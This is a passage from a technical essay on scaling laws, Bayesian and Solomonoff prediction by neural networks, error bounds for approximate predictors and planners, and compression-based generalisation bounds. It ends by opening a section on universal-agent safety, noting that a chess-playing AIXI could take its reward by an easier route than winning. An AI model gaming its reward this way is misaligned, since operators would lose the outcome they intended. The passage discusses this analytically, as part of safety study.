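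The extrapolation usually rests on a scaling law, a regular relationship between a network's log loss and the resources used to train it. In a typical scaling law, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^(−b), where C is the amount of computation. If b is 0.05, close to the value in early studies of language models, ten times as much computation lowers this part of the loss by 11 per cent. Halving it requires about a million times as much computation, which would take six years at the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

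Over a limited range, these laws have predicted the results of larger training runs well, although Genewein and colleagues note cases in which simple versions broke down. But predicting log loss accurately is not the same as predicting what a system will be able to do. Suppose a task takes ten steps and fails if any step is wrong. The system completes the task 11 per cent of the time if each step is 80 per cent reliable, 60 per cent of the time if each is 95 per cent reliable, and 90 per cent of the time if each is 99 per cent reliable. Steady improvement in per-step reliability therefore looks like a sudden new ability to anyone who measures only completed tasks.

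Extending the trend in effective compute also assumes that researchers will keep finding better methods, since those methods produce its threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The extrapolation is a forecast about the whole research effort, so success along that trend would not prove that today's training method was sufficient on its own.

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, shows that forecasts can be badly wrong in both directions. It consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player must work out. People could solve every game. Language models had by then done well on the static puzzles, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives those two models scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. A forecast based on the static puzzles would have been far too optimistic, and one based on the new scores would soon have proved far too pessimistic. In September,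 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That run used ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model keep notes. With software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory, the score was 99.9 per cent.

### Doubts about the learned route

Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that the basic recipe of training on text, fine-tuning and then freezing the weights will not reach human-level AGI. Researchers are trying to add continued learning after training, much longer memory, and more dependable decisions in interactive settings. AIXI has all of these by definition, since it updates on every percept, forgets nothing and plans to its horizon. The theory therefore describes reasonably well what current systems lack, but it is little help in building it.

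ARC Prize, one of the more persistent doubters, once described deep learning as "effectively memorizing answers and situations". At the end of 2025, it still thought AGI needed new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. It expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas too. Astra's score nine months later weakens any claim that learned systems can't handle unfamiliar games, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI needed a new idea to achieve it.

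The objection from efficiency has held up better. According to R&D World, Astra's standard run cost $26,098 and its higher-scoring run cost $18,817. In the higher-scoring run, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it completed, but the computation was still expensive. ARC Prize has long refused to count brute-force search as intelligence, and its contests limit computing time for that reason. The *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* for 2026 sets a target of 85 per cent on the private puzzles within those limits, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December.

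Case and Danger make a related argument from AlexNot. They think networks are flexible but unreliable outside their training data, while explicit programs are rigorous but narrow. They want to combine the two rather than return to purely hand-written programs, because they think a combination would learn from less data and be easier to inspect. Their own combined ARC-AGI-2 score gives some support to this view. AlphaEvolve gives it more, although in that system the explicit part is mostly a checker and the language model writes the programs.

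## Do trained neural networks approximate Solomonoff's predictor?

Case and Danger's contrast between networks and explicit programs would matter less if training could make a network behave like a weighted average of programs. There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this, because a Bayesian mixture has the lowest possible log loss on suitable training data. It is much less clear whether any real network has come close to the mixture of all programs.

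### Why low log loss leads to a Bayesian mixture

Suppose a network learns to predict coin tosses from millions of short sequences. Each sequence comes from a coin that lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time. The two coins are equally common, and nobody tells the network which one it is watching. Of the sequences that start with a head, four in five come from the coin that favours heads. The fraction of them in which the second toss is also a head is therefore

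0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Average log loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true frequency, so the best prediction after one head is 0.68. Bayes' rule gives the same number, but the network can learn it by matching frequencies, without anyone programming the rule into it.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, state the general result. If every training sequence comes from a freshly drawn task, then for any predictor Q

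average log loss of Q = average log loss of B + average KL divergence of Q from B

where B is the Bayesian mixture of the tasks, weighted by how often they occur. The divergence is zero only if Q and B always make the same predictions. In the coin example, a network that predicts 0.5 after the first head loses an extra 0.096 bits on average, and it can avoid this loss only by moving its prediction to 0.68.

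Solomonoff's predictor is also a Bayesian mixture, so the same method should work if the tasks are programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Universal Predictors* that the right training data are the outputs of random programs on a universal machine, because Solomonoff's predictor has the lowest log loss on those outputs.

The argument assumes that the network is large enough to represent the mixture, that training finds the weights that do so, and that the supply of data is unlimited. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the first two assumptions unrealistic and admit that granting them makes the conclusion a tautology. Some programs also run forever, so generating the data in practice requires limits on the programs' length, running time and output. With these limits, the network's target is a computable substitute for Solomonoff's mixture. Putnam's construction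 therefore gives a sequence that this substitute fails to predict, as it does for any computable predictor.

### Small networks compared with the exact mixture

For simple enough tasks, researchers can calculate the Bayesian mixture exactly and compare a trained network with it. Feder and Urbanke did this with transformers of up to 26 million weights. They trained one on the two coins above and another on coins with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, then tested both on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 tosses, the first transformer's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the corresponding exact mixtures was 2.290 bits, so the transformers benefited from the extra information about the coins almost exactly as much as the mixtures did.

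A harder task used 16 symbols, each standing for a pair of hidden values that changed independently. The table matching symbols to pairs differed in every sequence, so the network had to infer it each time. After 1,024 symbols, the exact mixture's loss was 0.038 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the source. The excess was about 0.14 bits for two-layer transformers, slightly more than for a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. It was 0.040 bits for eight-layer transformers with more training.

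Feder and Urbanke also tested transformers on data unlike anything in their training. This experiment used 64 symbols and kept the table the same throughout training. For the test, they shuffled the symbols. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's loss was still 2.309 bits per symbol, and the exact mixture's was 2.299. Neither could recover, because no hypothesis in the mixture allowed for a new table.

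A mixture that included all possible shufflings would have recovered. There are 64! of them, so it would have lost at most log₂(64!), or 296 bits, more in total than if it had been given the new table. The transformer loses that much about every 130 symbols. Solomonoff's predictor includes all the shufflings, since each is computable. The transformer had learned to predict much like a Bayesian mixture over a narrow class of sources, and it failed because it matched that mixture so closely. Feder and Urbanke add that matching the mixture's losses doesn't prove that a network calculates posterior probabilities internally.

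### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to make the class as wide as possible. They wrote a programming language with seven instructions for moving along a tape of numbers, raising or lowering a number, looping, and printing. Any random string of instructions is a valid program. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept up to 256 symbols of output.

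Most random programs do nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues obtained 137 times as many "interesting" programs by changing the probabilities of the instructions. They proved that, under mild conditions, the resulting mixture is still universal as long as every program keeps a positive probability. This agrees with Sterkenburg's point that the convergence proof requires only that the weights be positive.

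They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes. Four were recurrent, meaning they read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. These were a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (which retains information for longer), one with an added stack, and one with an added tape. The fifth was the transformer, which has direct access to every earlier symbol in its context. Each network was trained on 64 million sequences.

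Context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor for sequences from random context trees, so these sequences allowed one exact comparison. After training on them, the largest transformer matched context-tree weighting and the largest LSTM came close.

The networks can't be compared exactly with Solomonoff's predictor on the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper limit on its log loss. For example, if a tidied-up version of the program behind a sequence has a prior probability of 2^(−30), Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 30 bits on the whole sequence. On average, all the networks did better than this limit. That is an achievement, since the networks never saw the programs, but weak evidence that they were close to Solomonoff's predictor. Many other programs may print the same sequence, and their prior probabilities could bring the predictor's loss far below 30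 bits.

The networks trained on random programs were also tested on other data. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the transformers were slightly more accurate than random guessing. The LSTMs did best on context trees. Grau-Moya and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned reusable patterns, which is plausible, although random guessing is an easy baseline to beat.

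The networks had more trouble with longer sequences. They had trained on sequences of 256 symbols, and when tested on sequences of 1,024, the transformers failed while the LSTMs performed best. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the transformers failed because they received a fixed code for each position and had never seen the codes for positions after 256. Codes for the distance between symbols might have helped. Even if this one design choice caused the failure, it still shows that these networks were far from a predictor that improves as it gets more data.

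Even 64 million sequences cover few programs. A program with probability 2^(−60) has about a one in 18 billion chance of appearing among them. If no similar program appears either, the network's predictions for that program's output hardly affect the training loss. The derivation then gives no reason to expect those predictions to match the Bayesian answer, and they depend on how the network generalises.

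### From random programs to real data

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) replaced the random programs with random networks. He passed noise through an LSTM with random weights, passed some of the output through another, and so on. A computation can add structure to noise, such as characters that recur in predictable ways, though it cannot add information. Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million of the resulting sequences, each 512 characters long, and tested them on real data not used in training.

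Uniform guessing among the 256 possible characters takes 8 bits per character. Bloem's stricter baseline was a Markov model, which counts which characters have followed the last few characters earlier in the same context. The transformers beat the Markov model on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, and larger transformers did better, but they did not beat it on most of the small artificial tasks. The transformers never solved one task in which six random bits are followed by the same six in reverse, although a short program can encode the sequence at half a bit per character. Bloem concedes that "universal" slightly overstates what the method achieves.

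Bloem then trained one of the transformers further on Wikipedia and on the Linux source code. It reached about the same performance as a new transformer, but roughly a million sequences sooner. The comparison leaves out the 20 million artificial sequences used in its earlier training, which Bloem thinks is fair if many later tasks can reuse that training.

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, including Hutter, review a growing body of work of this kind in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026). They argue that a model trained to predict the next token of huge, varied data sets implicitly compresses the algorithms behind the data and performs a form of Bayesian inference. They also list open problems.

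*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network, the generator, to write the programs whose output the learner predicts. Both networks start with random weights. The generator's reward depends on whether learning from the output would move the learner's weights along the line of their recent progress. Output the learner has mastered would hardly move its weights, and noise would tend to move them in unrelated directions. If the generator were rewarded simply for output that is hard to predict, it could print random bytes.

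Cowsik and colleagues trained learners of several sizes on up to 34.36 billion bytes of program output and tested them on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. The log loss fell as computation increased, following a power law with exponents comparable to those from training on natural data. Equal exponents don't imply equal performance, since a power law also has a starting level and a floor, which can differ. Cowsik and colleagues never trained the learners on natural data, but they used the loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

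They also tried sampling programs from a fixed universal prior, the method closest to Solomonoff's theory, but its results improved substantially more slowly. A universal prior guarantees that every pattern will eventually appear, but useful patterns may be so rare that a learner sees few of them in any feasible amount of training. Self-play finds more of them by changing the mixture of programs during training. The derivation from log loss assumes a fixed mixture, so under self-play it no longer identifies the predictor the learner is approaching.

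### Prediction and compression

Arithmetic coding can turn any predictor that gives probabilities into a data compressor. Suppose a predictor gives every bit a 0.8 probability of being 1, and the data are 1, 1, 0. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each bit, the sender assigns the bottom 80% of the current interval to 1 and the top 20% to 0, then keeps the part that matches the bit. The first 1 narrows the interval to 0–0.8, the second 1 narrows it to 0–0.64, and the 0 narrows it to 0.512–0.64.

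The sender then transmits enough binary digits to identify a smaller interval inside this one. Here 1001 is enough, because all binary fractions that start with these digits lie between 0.5625 and 0.625. The receiver runs the same predictor, makes the same divisions and recovers the data. The final interval is 0.128 wide, and −log₂ 0.128, about 2.97 bits, is exactly the predictor's total log loss. Rounding adds at most about two bits to the whole message, however long it is.

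A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If it gives a string a code of ℓ bits, one can treat 2^(−ℓ) as the string's probability and predict from that. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor, and training a language model to reduce its log loss is the same as training it to compress text.

Researchers were using neural networks as compressors in this way by the 1990s. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to large language models, which turned out to be strong compressors even for kinds of data outside their training. Enthusiasts took this to suggest that the models had learned something general about patterns.

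But the receiver needs the model as well as the message. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so using it to send a one-gigabyte file would mean sending more than 140 gigabytes. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, report that large models compress worse than standard programs once their size is counted. They also trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound. These consistently beat the standard compressors even with their weights included, but generally did poorly on kinds of data missing from their training.

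If a model's weights were fixed without using the file, good compression is evidence of good prediction, whatever the model's size. It is not evidence that the model has found a short program for the file, which is the kind of description whose length Kolmogorov complexity measures. Such a program would have to include the weights, and a huge model's weights may store a great deal of knowledge. The small transformers are more likely to have found short descriptions, but they transfer poorly, so they are weak candidates for universal predictors.

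### Do networks prefer simple hypotheses?

A network could predict many kinds of data and still differ from Solomonoff's predictor in which patterns it favours. Several lines of research suggest that networks favour simple patterns, though each line of research measures simplicity differently.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as a compressor of labels, much as Goldblum and colleagues did with classifiers. They assume that it picks the rule with the lowest total of

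bits to describe the rule + number of examples × extra bits per example

Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits as low or high. The digit's colour is an easy but unreliable clue, and encoding the labels with a rule based on colour takes 1,000 bits plus 0.5 bits per example. A rule based on shape takes 5,000 bits plus 0.1 per example. A third rule also uses watermarks that show which collection each picture came from, and takes 50,000 bits with none added per example. The colour rule gives the shortest encoding up to 10,000 examples, the shape rule from there to 450,000, and the watermark rule after that. More data therefore first moves the network away from the misleading colour clue, then towards watermarks, which may fail on pictures from a new collection.

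Marty and colleagues built a test of this kind from coloured digits and report that trained networks switched between clues in the order the theory predicts. But they measure a rule's complexity by how easily that kind of network can learn it, so a simple rule need not have a short program. The network's design therefore plays the role of the reference machine.

Other researchers look for simplicity in the weights. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) reports that training makes the initially random weights of networks with two-valued weights more compressible. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) extends the approach to 100 pretrained image models, comparing their weights with random ones. These results fit the idea that learning is compression, but random weights are almost as incompressible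 as weights can be, so nearly any systematic change would make them simpler. A network with compressible weights may also compute a more complicated function than one with random weights.

A preference for simple rules also doesn't guarantee that training will find the simplest one. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) introduces a training objective for transformers that rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find it.

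Singular learning theory provides a more direct connection to Solomonoff. With n examples, a weight usually needs to be accurate only to about 1/√n, which takes ½ log₂ n bits to specify, or about 10 bits for a million examples. In a neural network, many combinations of weights give the same predictions, so specifying a good one may take far fewer bits. The main part of the total is λ log₂ n bits, where λ is the theory's learning coefficient. For two weights that affect the predictions separately, λ is 1, which gives about 20 bits for a million examples. If the predictions depend only on the product of the weights, and the correct product is zero, either weight can be zero while the other takes any value. λ is then ½, which gives about 10 bits.

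Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, proved that for independent examples, and under the theory's technical conditions,

Solomonoff's total log loss ≤ loss with the best weights + λ log n

apart from smaller terms. They construct a single program that picks a region of possible weights at random, prints an example using the weights at its centre, and keeps narrowing the region as it goes. The probability that it prints any given data stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact Bayesian average over all weights, however long the data. Since this program is part of Solomonoff's mixture, dominance does the rest.

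The theorem connects two notions of simplicity that had looked unrelated. It shows that Solomonoff's predictor does nearly as well as a Bayesian average over a network's weights. That average could still do much worse than Solomonoff's predictor, so the theorem doesn't show that networks approximate Solomonoff's predictor. The theorem also doesn't cover gradient descent, which finds one setting of the weights instead of averaging over them all.

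### Depth, context and the training text

Young and Witbrock propose the strongest version of the hypothesis, that transformers approximate Solomonoff's predictor better than any other existing method. They distinguish two ways this could be true. Gradient descent might approximate Solomonoff's updating while it trains the weights, or the trained transformer might do so when it reads a new sequence.

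People who think trained neural networks approximate Solomonoff's predictor have two main arguments. First, neural networks can in principle simulate any Turing machine, and a recurrent network with only 1,058 neurons can simulate a universal Turing machine. Second, large random networks seem to contain small subnetworks that learn a task well by themselves, an idea called the lottery ticket hypothesis. Training might pick out the useful subnetworks, much as Solomonoff's predictor gives more weight to programs that fit the data.

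The analogy between trained networks and Solomonoff's predictor is suggestive but loose. Simulating any machine requires unlimited memory, and networks often get it in theory by storing endless digits in a single neuron, which no real computer allows. Young and Witbrock also point out that programs running at once in one network would compete for the same neurons. And having a useful subnetwork for every task is very different from giving every program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, as Solomonoff's predictor does.

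A transformer's fixed number of layers is another limit, because a program may run for 1,000 steps before it prints its next symbol. Transformers can find shortcuts for finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no other memory. The number of layers needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so 1,000 steps might take a small multiple of ten layers. For programs without such shortcuts, a model can carry out more steps by writing out its reasoning, as Grau-Moya and colleagues point out.

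Finite context limits a transformer much as it limits the context trees. The depth-96 trees fail on the sequence 1, 01, 001, 0001 and so on. A transformer with a context of 4,096 symbols, the length Cowsik and colleagues used, must fail in the same way once a run of zeros is longer than 4,096.

Given these limits, Young and Witbrock suggest more weakly that a transformer might be a Solomonoff predictor with limited memory, or a Bayesian mixture of simpler machines such as finite automata. The second hypothesis fits the experiments better, since transformers have matched the predictions of exact Bayesian mixtures over coins and context trees but still struggle with some tasks that a short program can solve.

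Large language models also learn from a very different mixture of tasks. Their training text comes from people, so patterns carry weight in proportion to how often people write about them. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a universal prior gives little weight to most tasks that people care about. They suggest that the models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples could be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor. A Bayesian mixture of the patterns common in human writing would also learn tasks resembling those patterns from a few examples, so only tasks far from anything people write could distinguish the two explanations.

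## Which guarantees survive when the predictor is only approximate?

Training can bring a network close to a Bayesian mixture, but a gap nearly always remains, and Solomonoff's error bound covers only the exact mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) works out how much of the bound still holds for an approximation. A predictor close to the mixture does nearly as well on average, but it may do far worse in a particular environment.

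### Good on average, bad in a rare environment

Let η be the network's average extra log loss over a whole training sequence relative to the exact mixture or, equivalently, its KL divergence from that mixture. If η is 0.01 bits, the network's total squared error, averaged over environments weighted by how often they occur in training, exceeds the mixture's by at most η × ln 2, or about 0.007.

For a single environment with prior weight w, the limit is much looser:

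total expected squared error ≤ ln 2 × (√log₂(1/w) + √(η/w))²

For a weight of 2^(−20), about one in a million, the formula with no gap gives Solomonoff's limit, which is 14. With a gap of 0.01 bits, η/w is about 10,500 and the limit rises to 7,900. Each extra bit in the environment's program adds only 0.7 to Solomonoff's limit but doubles η/w.

Li and Teng show that errors of this size are possible by building a predictor that makes them. Their environment always outputs the same sequence, and the mixture gives the opening symbols of that sequence a probability of, say, 2^(−20). The new predictor copies the mixture except after this opening, where it treats each of the next 10,485 bits as a fair coin toss as long as the bits so far match the environment's sequence.

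Each of these bad predictions adds at most one bit to the log loss, but only about one training sequence in a million starts with the rare opening, so the average increase is at most 10,485/1,048,576, or just under 0.01 bits. In the environment itself, the opening appears every time, so the predictor makes all 10,485 bad predictions. Each adds ½ to the squared error, for a total of about 5,200. If the environment's weight is also close to one in a million, this error adds only about 0.005 to the average, so the two results agree.

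Solomonoff's own mixture contains infinitely many computable environments with openings rare enough for this, but Li and Teng build a separate predictor for each environment, and no single predictor has to fail in all of them. With a gap of 0.01 bits, the network's predictions can differ from the mixture's by a total squared error above 1 only in environments with a combined weight of at most 0.7 per cent, though these may include a task somebody cares about.

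The construction shows what can happen when the gap is small, but gradient descent may not produce errors in such awkward places. Li and Teng cite some evidence that it can. In earlier experiments, small networks that learned to imitate larger ones improved on average but got worse on rare classes and under-represented groups.

### When the tasks change

The same formula covers a change in the mix of tasks. Suppose no task is more than C times as common in use as it was in training. Replacing 1/w with C gives a limit on how far the network's average error exceeds that of the ideal mixture for the new tasks. With η at 0.01 bits, the limits are:

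| Largest increase in any task's frequency (C) | Limit on extra squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.007 |
| 10 times | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 8.9 |
| 10,000 times | 129 |
| 1,000,000 times | 7,600 |

About half of the limit at C = 100 would remain without a gap, because it takes some observations to raise the old mixture's weight on tasks that started with low probability. At C = 1,000,000, almost all of the limit comes from the gap.

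This gives developers a reason to add training data for rare but important tasks. If a family of tasks rises from one in a million training sequences to one in ten, its limit falls from 7,600 to 3.2, provided the network gets equally close to the new mixture. The old tasks still make up nine tenths of the data, and their limit is 0.17. Li and Teng use the same calculation to support mixing old data into fine-tuning, so that a network learns a new task without forgetting earlier ones.

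Changing the reference machine also changes the mix of tasks. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to 10 bits, the relative weight of an environment may change by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Ten extra bits of program length raise the error limit for the exact mixture by 7, while a network with a gap of 0.01 bits is only guaranteed an error limit of about 7,900 on the second machine's tasks. The invariance theorem therefore gives a much weaker guarantee for an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor than for the original.

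Applying any of this to a real language model requires knowing η and the task weights. Nobody can measure η for ordinary text, because it is the model's loss minus the lowest achievable loss, which is unknown, so low loss on a test set doesn't show that the gap is small. Researchers can calculate both quantities for artificial tasks. The best transformer in Feder and Urbanke's harder experiment came within about 0.002 bits per symbol of the exact mixture. Over 1,024 symbols that would add up to about 2 bits, or 200 times the gap in the example.

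Limited training data also add to the expected error. Li and Teng prove that this part of the error eventually shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows, but the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If each sequence is just 20 fair coin tosses and the network's other limitations leave a gap of 0.01 bits, the bound is uninformative until there are more than 10²⁰ training sequences. Li and Teng also leave open what happens on sequences longer than those in training.

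Li and Teng suggest two repairs. If developers know which category each training task belongs to, they can limit the gap in each category separately, so that good results in a common category can't mask failures in a rare one. They could also train on the square of each sequence's total log loss, which penalises rare, large losses more heavily. This replaces η/w in the bound with its square root, about 102 in the example. However, η then measures the shortfall on the new objective, and the bound grows slowly with sequence length.

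The paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test it. Li and Teng say they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them.

### A planner seeks out its model's mistakes

An agent that plans with an approximate model faces an additional danger, because it chooses which of the model's predictions to rely on. Suwandi illustrates this with a series of choices between two actions. Suppose the agent makes 20 choices and then receives a reward of 0 or 1. Every series of actions earns a reward of 1 half the time, except for choosing the first action all 20 times, which earns it a quarter of the time. The agent's model is right about every other series, but it predicts that this one earns a reward of 1 three quarters of the time.

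If the training data came from random choices, this series appeared about once in a million episodes, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average log loss. But a planner that compares all the series will pick this one because it has the highest predicted reward, and the agent's chance of success will fall from a half to a quarter. Searching for the highest estimate also finds overestimates.

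Suwandi measures the danger by policy coverage, κ, the largest factor by which any history and next action are more likely under the agent's policy than under the policy that collected the data. If the data collector pressed a button in 1 per cent of episodes and the agent always presses it, κ is 100. In the example with 20 choices, κ is about a million. The KL divergence between the model and the ideal mixture under the agent's policy is at most κη. If the data collector never pressed the button, κ is infinite and the model may predict anything about it, even when η is zero.

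The rarity of a task and the rarity of an action sometimes multiply. Suppose a task makes up one training episode in 1,000, and the data collector took some action in one episode in 100, whatever the task. While the agent's observations are the same in every task, episodes from all the tasks show what follows the action, so the coverage factor stays at 100. Once the observations identify the task, only one episode in 100,000 matches the agent's situation, and the factor is 100,000. With η at 0.01 bits, the limit on the squared difference between the model's predictions and the mixture's then rises from 0.7 to about 700.

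Partial evidence has an intermediate effect. If observations have raised the task's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the factor is 100 × 100, or 10,000. It doesn't matter whether the agent identifies the task before or after the rare action, because later predictions may depend on both. Suwandi proves that even a computable model can make errors of this multiplied size in infinitely many computable environments within one universal mixture. Adding more tasks to the training data would not prevent these errors if the data collector kept avoiding the same actions.

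Prediction errors matter to an agent only when they change its reward. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the model's error about the value of a policy is at most

δ + √(½ ln 2 × cη)

Here c can be any number from 1 upwards, and δ is the probability that the policy ever reaches a situation more than c times as likely as it was in training. For example, suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance per episode of reaching a situation the training data never covered, and every other situation is at most four times as likely as in training. With η at 0.01 bits, the limit is 0.02 + 0.12, or 0.14. The planner may overrate its chosen policy and underrate the best one, so if these figures hold for both policies, the agent's expected reward is within 0.28 of the best achievable under the mixture.

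A better model with a gap of 0.0001 bits would reduce the second term to about 0.01 but leave the first at 0.02. Suwandi gives examples showing that neither term can be dropped. The square root makes the bound weak when two policies are almost equally good. When the best policy is clearly better, an exact planner will still pick a best policy despite small errors in the model. For example, if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies with coverage factors of at most 4, and every inferior policy is worse by at least 0.3, any gap below 0.016 bits guarantees this.

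This guarantee concerns the average reward over tasks. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks. In one, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The buttons have the same average value, so even a tiny error in the model may determine which one the agent presses. The error doesn't change the average reward, but in one of the tasks the agent gets 0 when the other button would have given it 1.

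Developers can check part of the coverage condition. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the ratio, so developers can calculate it for any history if they recorded how likely each policy was to take each action. Such records don't exist for most text written by people. Human demonstrators may also have acted on information missing from the record, which would violate the theorem's assumptions. Estimating δ requires running the agent or a trustworthy simulation, and η is as hard to measure as before.

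Suwandi's theorems apply to finite lifetimes and to probabilities that add up to 1, so they don't directly cover AIXI with Levin's version of the mixture. Suwandi also applies the bounds to agents that defer to a mentor. The paper is another October 2026 preprint, and its main lower bound adapts Li and Teng's construction, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

### Guarantees from compressed size

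Statistical learning theory provides guarantees that don't require an ideal mixture. If someone picks a model before seeing any data, the probability that its error rate on n independent examples falls more than g below its true error rate is at most e^(−2ng²). But training picks the model after the data is available, so with enough candidates a bad one may fit the examples by luck. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that a simple model is less likely to fit by accident.

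 The bound turns this idea into a calculation by sharing out the risk. Suppose we accept a total failure probability of 5 per cent. A model with a K-bit description gets a share of 5 per cent × 2^(−K), and Kraft's inequality ensures that the shares add up to no more than the total. Setting e^(−2ng²) equal to the model's share and solving for g gives the formula behind the modest case for Occam's razor:

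g = √((K ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

For a million-bit model and 100 million independent examples, g is about 0.06. A model that gets 10 per cent of those examples wrong therefore has a true error rate of at most 16 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

Most of this is easy to check on a real model, since the developer can measure the compressed file's size, count the examples and calculate the training error. The developer must fix the compression scheme before anyone sees the data. It is hard to check the assumption that the examples are independent and come from the same source as future ones.

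The formula is useless when applied naively to a language model. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take up 112 billion bits. With 100 million independent documents, g is about 20, but an error rate can't exceed 1, so researchers call the bound vacuous. For log loss, a bound is vacuous if it is no better than guessing uniformly among all tokens, which gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token with a vocabulary of 50,000.

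*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) presented the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including some with over 800 million weights. Those bounds required compressing the models so much that they wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) then obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA 2 70B, which writes good text, after storing each weight in two to four bits. The 2024 paper counted tokens instead of documents, which gave it 1.2 trillion data points.

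Tokens in a document depend on one another, so this required a different guarantee. It bounds how well the model would predict if the next token in each context in the data were drawn again, but it doesn't cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the guarantee is still informative because many different tokens could follow most contexts. An estimate of the bounded quantity also correlated closely with accuracy on other tasks among GPT-2 models of different sizes.

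*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-based bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. In the paper's typical case, a model has one weight for every 20 training tokens and stores each weight in three bits. Its training loss is about 2.9 bits per token, and the bound adds 2.6, for a guaranteed loss of at most 5.5 bits. This is far better than uniform guessing, but it corresponds to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for the training loss. On the Pythia family of open models, the bound improved as the models grew.

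The size of the compressed model is still the largest part of the bound. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) reduces it by describing how to train a model instead of listing its weights. A student network proposes samples of text, and a teacher network trained on real data selects one for the student to learn from. The description records only these selections, which anyone with the same starting network and random numbers could use to repeat the training. Each selection takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so few bits are needed when the two nearly agree, however unpredictable the text is.

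The resulting descriptions took about one bit per weight. The bounds for models with up to billions of weights were the tightest so far, and larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. But the guarantee covers the student, and the teacher could behave differently. Making the list of selections would take far too long, so Qiu and colleagues calculated its expected length. Their paper is a preprint from July 2026, and its results still need independent replication.

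### Does compression imply generalisation?

These bounds don't show that every kind of compression helps. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) cite a known example of a network that memorises its training set while its internal representations look compressed. They propose measuring the training process instead. The network learns from growing blocks of data and predicts the labels in each new block before training on it. Their measure, prequential regret, is the total log loss of those predictions minus the final network's log loss on the same data.

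Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the difference between test and training performance. A measure based on the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the difference in log loss. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. Developers can calculate regret from the training data alone, but Yang and colleagues have not tested it on language models.

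The October 2026 preprint's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this correlation. It assumes that the trained weights leave enough uncertainty about the training labels, which nobody can verify directly for a real network. The bound also has to account for the information needed to describe how the examples were randomly split into training and test sets. With ten examples in each set, there are 184,756 possible splits. If a network gets ten of the 20 examples wrong, the chance that all ten land in the test set is 1 in 184,756, and accounting for the split makes the bound too weak to exclude even that. The same is true for sets of any size, so the bound never rules out a network that gets every test example wrong. The preprint therefore offers a promising measurement but no usable guarantee yet.

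The language-model bounds limit future loss, but only on average. In Finzi and colleagues' typical case, the extra 2.6 bits per token could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or an extra 15.6 bits on one token in six. They also note that predicting the next token well in text written by people may not ensure that the model writes good text itself. When the model writes, its earlier choices determine the contexts it has to handle, just as a planner's actions determine the situations it faces.

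## What has been proved about making universal agents safe?

AIXI could do harm even if its predictions were perfect. A chess-playing AIXI, for example, has no reason to win games if it has an easier way to get the reward its operators send for winning.

### The delusion box

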